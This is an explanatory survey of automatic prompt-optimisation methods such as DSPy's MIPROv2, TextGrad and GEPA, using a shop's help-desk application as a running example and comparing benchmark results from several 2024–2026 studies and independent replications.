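The first column compares three of the instruction searches on equal terms, and ProTeGi had the largest gain of the three, at 7.8 points. But searching for demonstrations added 12.6 points to the unimproved seed. Even random demonstrations, which take no extra work once the program has run the validation questions, added 6.6.

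Combining the two searches gave the best results. The figures at the bottom right required twice the original 32 passes, but Wan and colleagues came close to or matched them by dividing 32 passes between instructions and demonstrations.

Demonstrations seem to work well because the model copies their method. In one task, the model has to track dancers who keep swapping partners. A demonstration that listed every swap in order helped raise accuracy from 38% to 86%. In another, the model has to identify which of two statements is sarcastic. The best demonstrations gave the answer immediately, and the model did the same even though the instruction was to work in stages. Accuracy rose from 73% to 87%. Ariel and colleagues found that answer-only demonstrations can also do harm by making a model less likely to reason, so it makes sense to choose between the two kinds by search.

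Some searches for instructions end up adding demonstrations by accident. ProTeGi's best prompt for a task about the order of adjectives contained several worked examples, apparently copied from the error reports the proposer had seen. The full prompt scored 84.5%, compared with 71.0% without the examples and 80.5% with the examples alone. Wan and colleagues also found that the chosen demonstrations generalised better to new questions than the chosen instructions did, in every combination of model and task they checked.

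The benefit of adding ProTeGi's instructions to demonstrations varies with the model. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the seed prompt scored 75.1%, ProTeGi's instructions 80.4%, the seed prompt with chosen demonstrations 82.4%, and ProTeGi's instructions with demonstrations 84.5%. On Gemini 1.0 Pro, demonstrations found by random search raised the seed prompt's score from 65.8% to 72.8%, but adding ProTeGi's instructions lowered it slightly, to 72.3%.

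Demonstrations also beat rewritten instructions on average in the more recent experiment by Krazius and colleagues, but both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models that reason by default may gain less from copying worked steps, but neither study tested this.

Instructions and demonstrations help the shop in different ways. If the example "It never came, I want my money back" is labelled as a refund, a written rule is still needed to show whether the request for money or the missing parcel determined the label. A few real messages can convey how customers actually write, which is hard to put into a rule. Some optimisers, such as MIPROv2 in DSPy, therefore search for both. The shop's messages are short, so a few demonstrations add little to the cost of each request, but for an application that summarises long reports, even three could make every request several times longer.

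## How are the prompts of a multi-step application optimised together?

Many applications call a language model more than once. Suppose the shop wants software that sorts messages and also drafts replies. One call picks the category, ordinary code fetches the shop's policy for that category, and a second call writes a reply from the message and the policy. Staff mark each draft as fit to send or not, but nobody checks the category separately.

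A customer writes "It never came, I want my money back", and staff reject the draft reply, which says the company will chase the courier. The reply prompt may be at fault, but the first call may also have chosen "delivery", in which case the second call correctly followed the policy it was given. The score is zero either way. If an optimiser rewrites the reply prompt, it might add a line offering a refund for every missing parcel, which would fix this draft but spoil the replies to customers who still want their parcels.

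Working out which step deserves the credit or blame is known as credit assignment. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) tested several approaches. Changing one prompt at a time was slow and worked no better than the alternatives, partly because improving one step may not affect the final score until another step improves too. Another approach gave each prompt its own OPRO-style list of earlier versions, each with the whole application's score. Because this judges each prompt by the overall score, a good sorting prompt gets a low score whenever the reply prompt is bad.

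### Declaring the steps in DSPy

An optimiser can only work on several prompts if it knows where each one is and what it is for. In many applications, the prompts are long strings that developers have buried in the code. *DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the library, proposes that developers instead declare what goes into each model call and what should come out. A compiler then writes the prompts. The shop's application might look like this:

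```python
from typing import Literal
import dspy

class SortMessage(dspy.Signature):
    """Sort a message sent to an online shop's help desk."""
    message: str = dspy.InputField()
    category: Literal["refund", "delivery", "account"] = dspy.OutputField()

class HelpDesk(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.sort = dspy.Predict(SortMessage)
        self.reply = dspy.Predict("message, policy -> reply")

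    def forward(self, message):
        category = self.sort(message=message).category
        return self.reply(message=message, policy=POLICIES[category])
```

DSPy calls a declaration like `SortMessage` a signature. The sentence in triple quotes is the first instruction, and the next two lines name the input and the three permitted outputs. The reply step uses a shorter form that names only its inputs and output. `forward` sets the order of the steps, and `POLICIES` is the shop's table of policies.

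DSPy turns each signature into a prompt. An optimiser can later replace the instruction or add demonstrations without changing the rest of the code. It can also record a trace, which lists the inputs and outputs of every call during a rollout.

### Searching combinations with MIPROv2

MIPROv2 is DSPy's optimiser for instructions and demonstrations together. According to DSPy, it works in three stages:

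1. It runs the application on many training inputs and keeps the traces that end in a high score. Each step's part of a successful trace becomes a possible demonstration for that step.
2. It gives the proposer model the program's code, a preview of the data and some of these traces, and asks for several possible instructions for each prompt.
3. It tries combinations of instructions and demonstrations on small batches of examples and looks for the best combination.

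The first stage, called bootstrapping, supplies demonstrations for the sorting step even though nobody has labelled the categories. If staff accept a reply, MIPROv2 treats the category as correct too. This is usually sensible, but a reply can be acceptable even when the category is wrong. The mistake would then become an example for the model to copy.

The third stage is necessary because the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten instructions and ten sets of demonstrations for each of the shop's two prompts, there are 10,000 combinations, and testing them all on 60 messages would take 600,000 rollouts. MIPROv2 therefore builds a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts a combination's score from the scores of combinations already tried. The original version, MIPRO, uses the surrogate to choose a promising combination, tests it on a random batch, and updates the surrogate with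 the result. At regular intervals, it tests the combination with the highest average score on the full training set, and at the end it returns the best of those tested in full.

The surrogate uses the scores of many combinations to estimate which prompts are helping. If combinations with a particular sorting instruction tend to score well whatever the reply prompt, the search becomes more likely to try that instruction again. But it can only choose from the instructions written in stage two.

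Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven programs, with Llama 3 8B as the task model and usually GPT-3.5 as the proposer. The table shows test scores for four of the programs, averaged over five runs.

| Program | Original | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that require two articles | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| The same, with rules for the answer's format | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
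| Finding evidence for claims | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

MIPRO had the highest average on five of the seven programs, and its lead was statistically significant on four. Demonstrations alone produced most of the gain on most tasks. The exception is the second row, where the required format depends on whether the answer is a person, a date or a place. A few demonstrations cannot cover all these cases, so written instructions helped more.

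The shop's rule about lost parcels is of this kind, so the shop should write it into the seed prompt it gives the optimiser. The researchers' own seed prompt stated the format rules, and they warn that their optimisers could not infer every rule of a complex task without such a prompt.

### Passing criticism backwards

TextGrad extends the analogy between written criticism and gradients to several steps. In a neural network, the chain rule shows how an early setting affects the final error. If the shop's application were made of numbers, with $p_1$ for the sorting prompt, $c$ for the category, $r$ for the reply and $L$ for the error, the rule would be

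$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial r}\cdot\frac{\partial r}{\partial c}\cdot\frac{\partial c}{\partial p_1}$$

Each factor in the chain rule measures how a small change in one quantity affects the next. TextGrad replaces these factors with comments from a language model. In an application that sorts messages into categories and then replies to them, the first comment might be that the reply should have offered a refund. The next might be that the category should have been "refund", and the one after that might be that the sorting prompt should give priority to requests for money. TextGrad then calls a language model again to rewrite the prompt based on that last comment.

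This gives each step its own criticism, which a single overall score cannot do. However, a comment is a model's guess about what went wrong, whereas a derivative follows from the calculation itself. If the model wrongly blames the reply's tone, its comments on earlier steps will be based on that mistake. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that every change based on written criticism needs a test, because nothing checks the criticism automatically. Melcer and colleagues' tests with false answers also cast doubt on the analogy with derivatives.

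### How GEPA works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine written criticism with an evolutionary search. The name is short for "Genetic-Pareto". Each candidate in the search is a complete set of prompts for the application. GEPA first divides the training examples into a feedback set, which the proposer may see, and a validation set. It scores the seed on every validation example and then repeats these steps:

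1. Pick a parent from the pool of candidates.
2. Run the parent on a small batch from the feedback set and record the traces, the scores and any written feedback. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* gives a default batch of three examples.
3. Select one of the application's prompts, taking each in turn. Show the proposer that prompt, its part of the traces and the feedback, and ask for a new instruction.
4. Run the changed application on the same batch. If the score has not improved, discard the change.
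5. If it has improved, run the new candidate on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) reproduces the default request to the proposer. The template contains the current instruction and examples of inputs, responses and feedback, along with directions to infer a detailed description of the task and write a new instruction.

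GEPA rewrites the prompts in turn, without first working out which one caused a failure. If the sorting step is at fault and GEPA rewrites the reply prompt, the new version will probably fail the batch test, and the attempt will have used six rollouts. A useless change can also pass a batch of three by luck, so the full validation is still necessary.

The written feedback can be more informative than the score. For a program that writes code, it might include the compiler's error messages. For the shop, a staff member could add "the customer asked for money, so use the refund policy" to a rejected draft. Agrawal and colleagues suggest collecting such explanations where people already grade the outputs.

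The choice of parent is the "Pareto" part. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. Suppose the pool contains three candidates, which GEPA has scored on four validation messages:

| Candidate | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

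GEPA first lists the candidates with the top score on each message. These are A and C on message 1, B on message 2, A and B on message 3, and all three on message 4, where they all score zero. It then removes C, because A matches it on three messages and beats it on message 3. A and B have the same average but solve different messages, so neither dominates the other. Each appears on three of the four lists, and GEPA picks a parent with probability proportional to that count, so A and B each have a 50% chance.

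Now suppose a rewrite of A produces D, which solves messages 1, 3 and 4. D dominates A, so A drops out. A search that always continued from the candidate with the best average would now use only D. GEPA still picks B 40% of the time, because B is the only candidate that solves message 2 and it ties with D on message 3. A descendant of B might solve the messages that D solves and still solve message 2.

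An optional step called merging is meant to combine such strengths directly. If one line of candidates has a good sorting prompt and another has a good reply prompt, GEPA can put both into one application.

### GEPA's results

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks. Two are sets of mathematics problems, and the other four test answering questions that require several articles, checking claims, following instructions, and getting help from an outside model without revealing private information. They compared GEPA with other prompt optimisers and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. The table gives average scores from the 2026 version of their paper.

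| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GEPA also needed far fewer rollouts than GRPO, with an average budget of 3,936 per benchmark compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation. On one benchmark, it reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts.

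GEPA scored 19 points higher than GRPO on the multi-article questions and 13.7 points higher on claim checking, but six points lower on AIME, a set of 30 competition problems. GRPO improved the multi-article score by only one point, which suggests that it learned little in the rollouts it had. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The results are good evidence that GEPA learns more from a limited number of rollouts, but weaker evidence that rewriting prompts can replace training when a company can afford a longer run.

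One experiment isolated the effect of Pareto selection. On four of the benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA improved the average score by 12.4 points with Pareto selection, 6.1 points when the search always continued from the best candidate, and 5.1 points with a beam of four, as in ProTeGi. The method of choosing which candidate to continue from therefore accounts for about half of GEPA's gain on these tasks.

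The prompts that GEPA writes consist mostly of detailed instructions. In the multi-article application, the seed prompt for the second search was only "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA added that the second search should find what the first one missed. For instance, if the first article gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. A general prompt for writing search queries would be unlikely to include this description of the step's purpose within the application.

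GEPA did better with instructions alone than MIPROv2 with instructions and demonstrations, and its prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter. This differs from what Wan and colleagues and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found with earlier models. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change mainly to newer models following instructions better, and also to GEPA's design. They did not rerun the older optimisers' tests on old and new models, so their results cannot separate the two causes.

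The prompts that GEPA developed for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points when used unchanged. MIPROv2 and TextGrad produced smaller gains, even though they optimised prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. This is encouraging for a tool that recommends prompts, because an instruction that explains the task may stay useful when the developer switches models.

These figures come from the developers, not from independent comparisons. The cost of a run also depends on the proposer, the model that writes the prompts. DSPy's estimate for a medium run on a two-prompt application with 100 examples is about 12 to 36 calls to the proposer. If GPT-4o writes the prompts and GPT-4o-mini runs them, those calls often cost more than all the rollouts.

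### A fault that GEPA did not find

The sharpest criticism of GEPA comes from *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a paper at a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested GEPA on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which take a single model call, and started it from a seed prompt with a structural fault. The seed, which they identify as GEPA's official one for GSM8K, asked for a JSON object with the final answer in the first field and the working in the second.

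A language model writes from left to right, so a prompt that puts the answer field before the working makes it commit to an answer before it has worked through the problem. Qwen3-4B, with its built-in reasoning switched off, solved 23.81% of the problems with this prompt. GEPA's search lowered its accuracy to 13.50%. Swapping the two fields in the original prompt raised it to 85.59%.

The proposer, Qwen3-8B, received wrong answers with faulty working and attributed them to a lack of careful reasoning. It added advice to check calculations, show intermediate results and interpret phrases such as "round trip" correctly. This advice applied only to the second field, which the model filled in after the answer, too late to affect it. The seed prompt also included a warning that any departure from its format would cause an error, and every rewrite kept the format. When Liu and colleagues classified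 the proposer's explanations, they found none that mentioned the order of the fields.

Their own optimiser, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the same seed. One agent proposes three explanations for the errors, and a separate agent rewrites the prompt once for each. VISTA tests the three versions on the same batch and records which explanation led to the best one. It also occasionally starts again from a blank prompt.

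The explanations usually come from a list of common faults that the researchers wrote by hand. The first item is an output format that puts the final answer before the reasoning, which was the fault in the seed. When the agent had to think of explanations without the list, VISTA scored only 22.97%. The experiment shows that a checklist helps when it includes the fault, but gives little evidence of how VISTA would handle a fault its designers had not foreseen. From the corrected seed, GEPA reached 86.53% and VISTA 87.34%, so the more elaborate method gained less than one percentage point.

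The evidence that GEPA lowered the score to 13.50% is weaker than the evidence that it failed to raise it. With GPT-4o-mini as the proposer, GEPA finished at 23.43%, about where it began. Liu and colleagues used one random seed and small proposers, and a stronger model might well notice the order of the fields. In the search they illustrate, GEPA's best prompt scored 38% on 50 validation problems, compared with 26% for the starting prompt. The drop from 38% in validation to 13.50% on the test set is too large to be explained by a lucky choice among a few prompts, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

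GEPA can recover from a bad seed prompt. *ESPO* (2026), which presents a rival optimiser, started several methods from deliberately weak prompts on seven datasets. GEPA reached an average of 70.91%, a little behind ESPO's 74.67% and far ahead of the methods that don't analyse errors. One of the weak prompts asked the model to classify a tweet as leaning "negative". Examples and feedback soon reveal a fault like that, but they are less likely to reveal a faulty format, because the errors it causes look like bad arithmetic.

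Such a fault can also stay hidden until the model changes. Liu and colleagues ran GEPA from the defective seed with GPT-4.1 Mini as the task model, and the resulting prompt scored 22.74% when used with Qwen3-4B. They think the stronger model had compensated for the bad format, so GEPA got no signal to correct it. Agrawal and colleagues instead moved prompts from a weaker model to a stronger one, where this problem is less likely to appear.

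A tool that recommends prompts can most easily protect against this problem by starting from a good seed prompt. A default template that puts the working before the answer would have prevented it without a search.

### Coding agents that edit the whole application

Some of the newest systems use a coding agent to diagnose failures, which can open the application's files, read long traces and run tests. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent runs the application, sorts the failures by the step that caused them and proposes one change. A second agent checks that the change doesn't leak test data or alter the scoring, and the system keeps the change only if the validation score improves. FAPO tries changing the prompts first. If this stops helping and the traces point to a problem in the application's structure, it may change settings or add steps.

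On the multi-article questions with GPT-4.1 Mini, the agent sorted the failures into 13 answers that were nearly right but too wordy, 8 refusals to answer and 17 wrong answers. An instruction to be brief raised the share of exact matches on the validation set from 39.2% to 65.7%, and a rule to always give an answer raised it to 70.3%. As in many earlier experiments, much of the gain came from giving answers in the form the scorer required.

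Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA on six benchmarks with three models. FAPO did better in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and its average advantage across all 18 was 14.1 points. But in six comparisons, FAPO changed the structure of the application, which this version of GEPA could not do, and its average advantage in those six was 33.8 points. In the other 12, where both systems changed only prompts, FAPO won nine and its average advantage was about 4.3 points.

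The structural changes were simple. For claim checking, FAPO added one or two rounds of searching to the original three, which no prompt could have done. For instruction following, it added ordinary code that enforces the requirements on the finished answer, which is more dependable than using a prompt. However, FAPO did not always find these changes. On instruction following with Gemma 3 12B, it averaged 62.3% over three trials, with a standard deviation of 28.8 points. One version of GEPA has since dropped the restriction. Its project page lists an option that rewrites whole DSPy programs, including the order of the steps.

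Park and colleagues' AutoSaddler applies the same idea to agents that carry out long tasks. It edits the agent's prompts, its tools and the code that controls it. After each edit, it compares the traces from before and after, and records which tasks the edit fixed and which it broke. It uses the records from all earlier attempts when it builds the next version. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed in the main tests.

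| Benchmark | Original agent | GEPA | AutoSaddler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 (assistant on a simulated phone) | 53.0 | 54.6 | 62.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 37.3 | 42.5 | 46.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 40.0 | 42.5 | 50.0 |

The test tasks came from different groups than the training tasks, such as different software projects, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the gains. But each figure comes from a single optimisation run. A second run on GAIA2 reached 58.6%, and the ten-point gain on Terminal-Bench is a difference of four tasks out of 40.

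Park and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When a single model call replaced the agent's investigation of each failure, the GAIA2 score fell from 62.0% to 57.8%. When they removed both the validation set and the review of what each edit had fixed or broken, the score fell to 50.6%, no better than the original agent. That version fixed about as many failures on the validation tasks as the full system, but it broke more tasks that had worked. One of its edits forced the agent to use a new tool whenever it sent a message to the user, and the share of previously successful tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%.

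When its choice of edits was unrestricted, AutoSaddler made 91.5% of them to text such as prompts, tool descriptions and reminders. Text edits fixed failures about as often as code edits (58% against 55%), but their regression rate was 17%, compared with 8% for code edits.

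## Do the gains hold up in independent tests?

The people who invented these methods reported most of the gains described so far, and they also chose the tasks, seed prompts and budgets. In 2026, other researchers ran the same optimisers on a wider range of tasks. GEPA's gains on its original benchmarks largely held up. On other tasks, results ranged from very large improvements to substantial losses, and many searches changed almost nothing.

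### Six methods on four tasks

The least favourable results come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*. They ran six methods on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model. Each run tried about 100 prompts on 20 training questions, and the researchers then tested the best prompt on 100 other questions. In 49% of the 72 runs, that prompt scored below the unoptimised one. The unoptimised prompts scored between 68.0 (on HelpSteer2) and 82.4 (on Feedback-Bench). The table shows how many points each method added or lost on average.

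| Method | HelpSteer2 | Feedback-Bench | WildBench | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoPrompt | +6.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Promptbreeder | +6.6 | +1.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| PROSE (the researchers' own) | +6.4 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| OPRO | +5.8 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| DSPy-style demonstrations | +1.8 | −0.5 | −3.8 | +0.2 |
| APE | +1.3 | −0.1 | −0.9 | +0.6 |

Searches can do little harm and still produce a coin-flip result, because a prompt exactly as good as the original will score below it about half the time by chance. On Feedback-Bench, WildBench and XSum, the average change across the six methods was a loss of less than one point, so most searches made little difference.

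The 49% failure rate is also an average over tasks with very different results. On HelpSteer2, all six methods raised scores on average, by up to 6.8 points, so most of the failures must have come from the other three tasks. If no run on HelpSteer2 failed, about 65% of the runs on the other tasks did.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model responds by default. HelpSteer2 requires it to rate answers against a rubric and return the ratings as JSON. Haiku can do this, but it writes ordinary prose unless instructed otherwise. The three methods that gained more than six points all arrived at the same structure. The other tasks accept prose, so there was no missing format for the searches to find. With only 20 training questions, the scores were also too noisy to identify small improvements, and some of the iterative methods overfitted.

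The shop's first bare prompt had the same fault, since it never mentioned JSON. A search can find such a requirement from the scores, but a developer who already knows it can put it in the prompt.

The explanation is plausible, though it rests on one successful task. On Nova Lite, a cheaper Amazon model, only one of the six methods improved results on HelpSteer2, while four improved them on Feedback-Bench, where only one had helped Haiku. A tool therefore couldn't predict from the task alone whether a search would improve results.

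The researchers propose that developers test whether a search is worthwhile by generating 10 to 20 candidate prompts and comparing the best one with the original on 20 questions. A lead of more than two points suggests that it is. They estimate that the test takes ten minutes and costs about $5. The rule separates HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks on Haiku, but they did not try it on new tasks. It suits graded scores better than right-or-wrong answers. On 20 of the shop's messages, one extra correct answer adds five points, so the best of 20 prompts could easily pass by luck.

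### Do the prompts in a pipeline depend on each other?

Tools that optimise several prompts together assume that the best prompt for one step depends on the prompts for the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pipelines of two model calls. The first call processes the input and the second writes the final answer. They generated ten prompts for each step and ran all 100 pairs on 30 examples. With three tasks and two models, that made 18,000 evaluations.

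Suppose a new sorting prompt raises the share of acceptable replies at the shop by four points, and a new reply prompt raises it by three. If the prompts don't interact, using both should raise it by seven. If they do, some pairs will score much higher or lower than the sum predicts. The researchers used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible causes. Interaction accounted for between 0.18% and 2.15% of the variation, no more than chance would produce. When they picked the best prompt for each step separately, that pair scored within 3.3 points of the best pair in the grid.

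However, the prompts had little effect of any kind. The choice of prompt for either step explained less than 1% of the variation, whereas differences between questions explained 19% to 91%. The ten prompts varied in strategy, tone and structure, but none came from an optimiser that had tried to fit the steps together. The experiment shows that two reasonable prompts usually work together, but it does not show that joint optimisation has no value.

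The researchers expect more interaction in pipelines that have at least three steps, loop back to an earlier step or pass structured data. The shop's first call passes a category that determines which policy the second call receives, so its application may be closer to those pipelines than to the ones in the experiment. A developer could run the same kind of grid on their own application for an estimated $80.

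### A plain search against GEPA

Unlike the six methods, GEPA is built around criticism of the task model's errors. *Simplicity Goes Far* compared GEPA with a deliberately simple search on the six benchmarks that GEPA's developers had used. The simple search works like APE and does not use the task model's errors. If it does as well as GEPA, GEPA's criticism and evolutionary selection may be adding little.

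The table gives averages per benchmark with GPT-4.1 Mini. The costs include the final test.

| Method | Average score | Rollouts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised prompts | 50.20 | none | $0.43 |
| MIPROv2 (heavy setting) | 56.85 | 3,936 | $10.84 |
| GEPA | 61.14 | 3,936 | $11.34 |
| GEPA with merging | 60.53 | 3,936 | $9.63 |
| Plain search | 61.14 | 1,761 | $7.70 |

The plain search matched GEPA's average with 55% fewer rollouts and at 32% lower cost, but the two did well on different tasks. GEPA led by 6.0 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require several articles, and by 4.7 on a set of mathematics problems. The plain search led by 5.0 points on checking claims, 4.0 on protecting private information and 1.7 on following instructions.

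This comparison used one seed, meaning one random starting point, and unequal budgets. On the claim-checking task, the plain search scored 45.67 with 620 rollouts, below GEPA's 49.67. The table instead reports a longer run of 7,068 rollouts, slightly more than GEPA had on that task. The plain search therefore did not use fewer rollouts on every task, and the decision to extend that run raised its average.

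In additional runs, raising the plain search's budget from 1,020 to 6,120 rollouts cut GEPA's lead on HotpotQA from 6.0 points to 1.3. On the mathematics problems, tripling the budget raised the validation score but lowered the test score, probably because a longer search has more chances to pick a prompt that scores well on the validation problems by luck.

The results cast more doubt on the explanation for GEPA's gain than on the gain itself. GEPA improved the average by 10.9 points, close to the 12.2 its developers reported for the same model. Zhou and Cheng also found that much of the selection procedure may be unnecessary. When their method chose at random which promising prompts to validate in full, it averaged 21.96% on Llama 3.1 8B and 45.15% on Qwen3.5-9B, against GEPA's 21.29% and 43.02%, though they did not equalise the two methods' costs.

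The plain search has some further support for classification. *Simplicity Goes Far* used it to replace the reinforcement learning in an optimiser called StablePrompt. Accuracy on two groups of classification tasks stayed within half a point of the original's, with about a third of the computation. But reinforcement learning scored 1.8 points higher on exam questions and 2.3 points higher on a group of text-generation tasks.

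Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), who work at the software company UiPath, developed a rival optimiser in which a single agent inspects failures and revises the prompts. In *Simplicity is Enough*, they put the cost of running GEPA on the six benchmarks at $64.50, or just under $11 each, and the cost of their own method at $17.40. These measurements, made on a small model, are far below Zhang and colleagues' rough estimate of $1,000 to $5,000 for optimising with DSPy.

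At these prices, the difference in cost between optimisers matters less than the work of labelling examples. The length of the winning prompt can matter more, because the developer pays for it with every request. GEPA's prompts for HotpotQA came to 2,105 tokens, compared with 591 for the plain search. At the audit's prices, the extra text would cost about $600 per million requests, before any discount for repeated text.

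### How much two runs can differ

GEPA draws its training batches at random, and the proposer's suggestions vary, so two searches from the same starting prompt can produce prompts of different quality. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated GEPA's searches with different random seeds, usually three per task, and tested each result on 300 examples. With GPT-4.1 Mini, HotpotQA scores averaged 58.2, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. It was 0.8 points on following instructions and 4.7 on another set of questions that require several facts.

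With a standard deviation of four points, two searches will differ by four to five points on average. GEPA's six-point lead over the plain search on HotpotQA, from one run of each, could therefore be partly luck. So could many of the small differences between rival optimisers in the published tables.

Occasionally a run scores far worse than expected. Zhao and colleagues tried nine ways of configuring GEPA's merging step on five tasks and two models. Three of the 90 results were at least 20 points below GEPA without merging, and the worst was 35.7 points below. When they repeated failed runs on Qwen3-8B with other seeds, the scores were within a few points of the unmerged version. A developer who ran the search only once could have got one of the bad prompts.

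Results can still vary between runs when the budget is small. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) limited optimisers to 250 calls and ran each three times per task. The standard deviations for MIPROv2 and GEPA ranged from almost nothing to about six points.

Singh (2026) argues in *MAGE* that researchers should treat these optimisers as coupled random processes, in which one lucky or unlucky step influences the next. MAGE extends a GEPA-style loop with a memory of earlier searches, selection on several objectives and an adjustable judge. In one version, raising the number of candidates per round from three to five increased average accuracy on hard arithmetic problems from 39.3% to 55.6%, while the standard deviation rose from 4.7 to 17.5 points. The five-candidate setting had only three runs, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

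Singh also compared the optimisers with fixed prompts. With 30 training examples and GPT-4o-mini, GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0% and MAGE's 46.4%. The plain seed prompt scored 62.4%, and a structured prompt for mathematics scored 70.0%. Singh attributes GEPA's low score to overfitting, since a few clustered failures among 30 examples can push a prompt towards a narrow strategy.

The evidence for such a striking failure is weak. Singh used a reimplementation of GEPA and tested it on 50 problems. The paper also gives the seed prompt's accuracy as about 33% elsewhere. If that is the right baseline, GEPA made almost no difference.

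Other evidence supports the more modest advice to try a good fixed prompt before running a search. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), hand-written step-by-step prompts beat GEPA's final prompt on both benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But GEPA had apparently optimised that prompt for a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the result mainly illustrates the risk of moving prompts between models. The scores also differ by multiples of about 2.8 points, which suggests that each test set had only 36 questions.

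### Teams of agents

Optimising prompts is harder when several agents work together, because a change to one agent's prompt alters what the others receive. Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, adapted GEPA to such systems and tested it on nine reasoning, coding and tool-use tasks. The task model was Qwen3.5-9B, with its built-in reasoning switched off. Each search had 25 training and 25 validation examples, and the researchers kept the new prompts only if they beat the originals in validation. The table shows averages across the nine tasks.

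| Arrangement | Original prompts | After GEPA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 49.9 | 54.1 | +4.2 |
| Separate agents that vote | 58.3 | 57.8 | −0.5 |
| A chain of agents | 58.4 | 58.9 | +0.5 |
| A coordinator with workers | 56.2 | 57.8 | +1.6 |
| Agents that all exchange messages | 59.0 | 61.3 | +2.3 |

Every kind of team did better with its original prompts than the single agent did after optimisation. For these tasks, changing the application's structure helped more than optimising the prompt, although it took more model calls.

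The averages include some large losses. When separate agents voted on answers to mathematics problems, the new prompts lowered accuracy from 76% to 60%, even though they had done better in validation. With a coordinator and ten agents, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 17% to 5%. Across the two tasks on which Bai and Shi varied the number of agents, GEPA raised scores by 2.4 points with two agents but lowered them by 2.1 with ten.

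They also compared ways for agents to pass messages. GEPA raised scores by an average of 1.6 points when agents used free prose and 4.3 points when they used a fixed JSON format. The researchers take this as a sign that structure gives optimisation more room to improve scores. But the JSON teams started with lower scores and ended at 22.1%, compared with 22.8% for free prose, so most of their gain only made up for the lower start. With a version of MIPRO, the JSON teams finished ahead, at 24.1% compared with 21.3%.

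### Why the results differ so much

The size of the gain depends heavily on the quality of the first prompt. The largest gain in Bai and Shi's experiments was 24 points, when a chain of agents that calls software functions rose from 60% to 84%. They built this chain with a framework called CrewAI. A chain built for the same task with another framework, LangGraph, fell from 84% to 80%. The scores suggest that the test had only about 25 items, so each item would be worth four points. But the pattern was similar on a larger coding test, where the CrewAI chain rose from 62% to 80% and the LangGraph chain only from 82% to 84%.

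Inventors of prompt optimisers, including GEPA's, often start from weak or minimal prompts, which leave a lot of room for improvement. In *ESPO*, GEPA raised the average score of deliberately weak prompts from 31% to about 71%. Starting from such prompts fairly tests whether an optimiser can find missing instructions, but it overstates the gain a developer with a careful prompt should expect.

In a pilot for *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on HotpotQA, starting from a prompt they had already tuned by hand. After 1,290 rollouts and almost ten hours on local hardware, GEPA returned the same prompt. Their main experiment started from one-line prompts and used two recent reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, but GEPA still did not improve the HotpotQA score. On DeepSeek the score fell by 0.6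 points, which was not statistically significant, and on Qwen the search kept the original prompt.

Their version of HotpotQA supplied the relevant paragraphs along with some irrelevant ones. In the version that GEPA's developers used, the application has to find the articles itself, so there is more to explain in the prompt. GEPA still helps with that version on newer models. In a rerun by Dumitrescu and colleagues, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 60.2% to 69.7%. They were promoting a rival method, so they had no incentive to exaggerate GEPA's gain.

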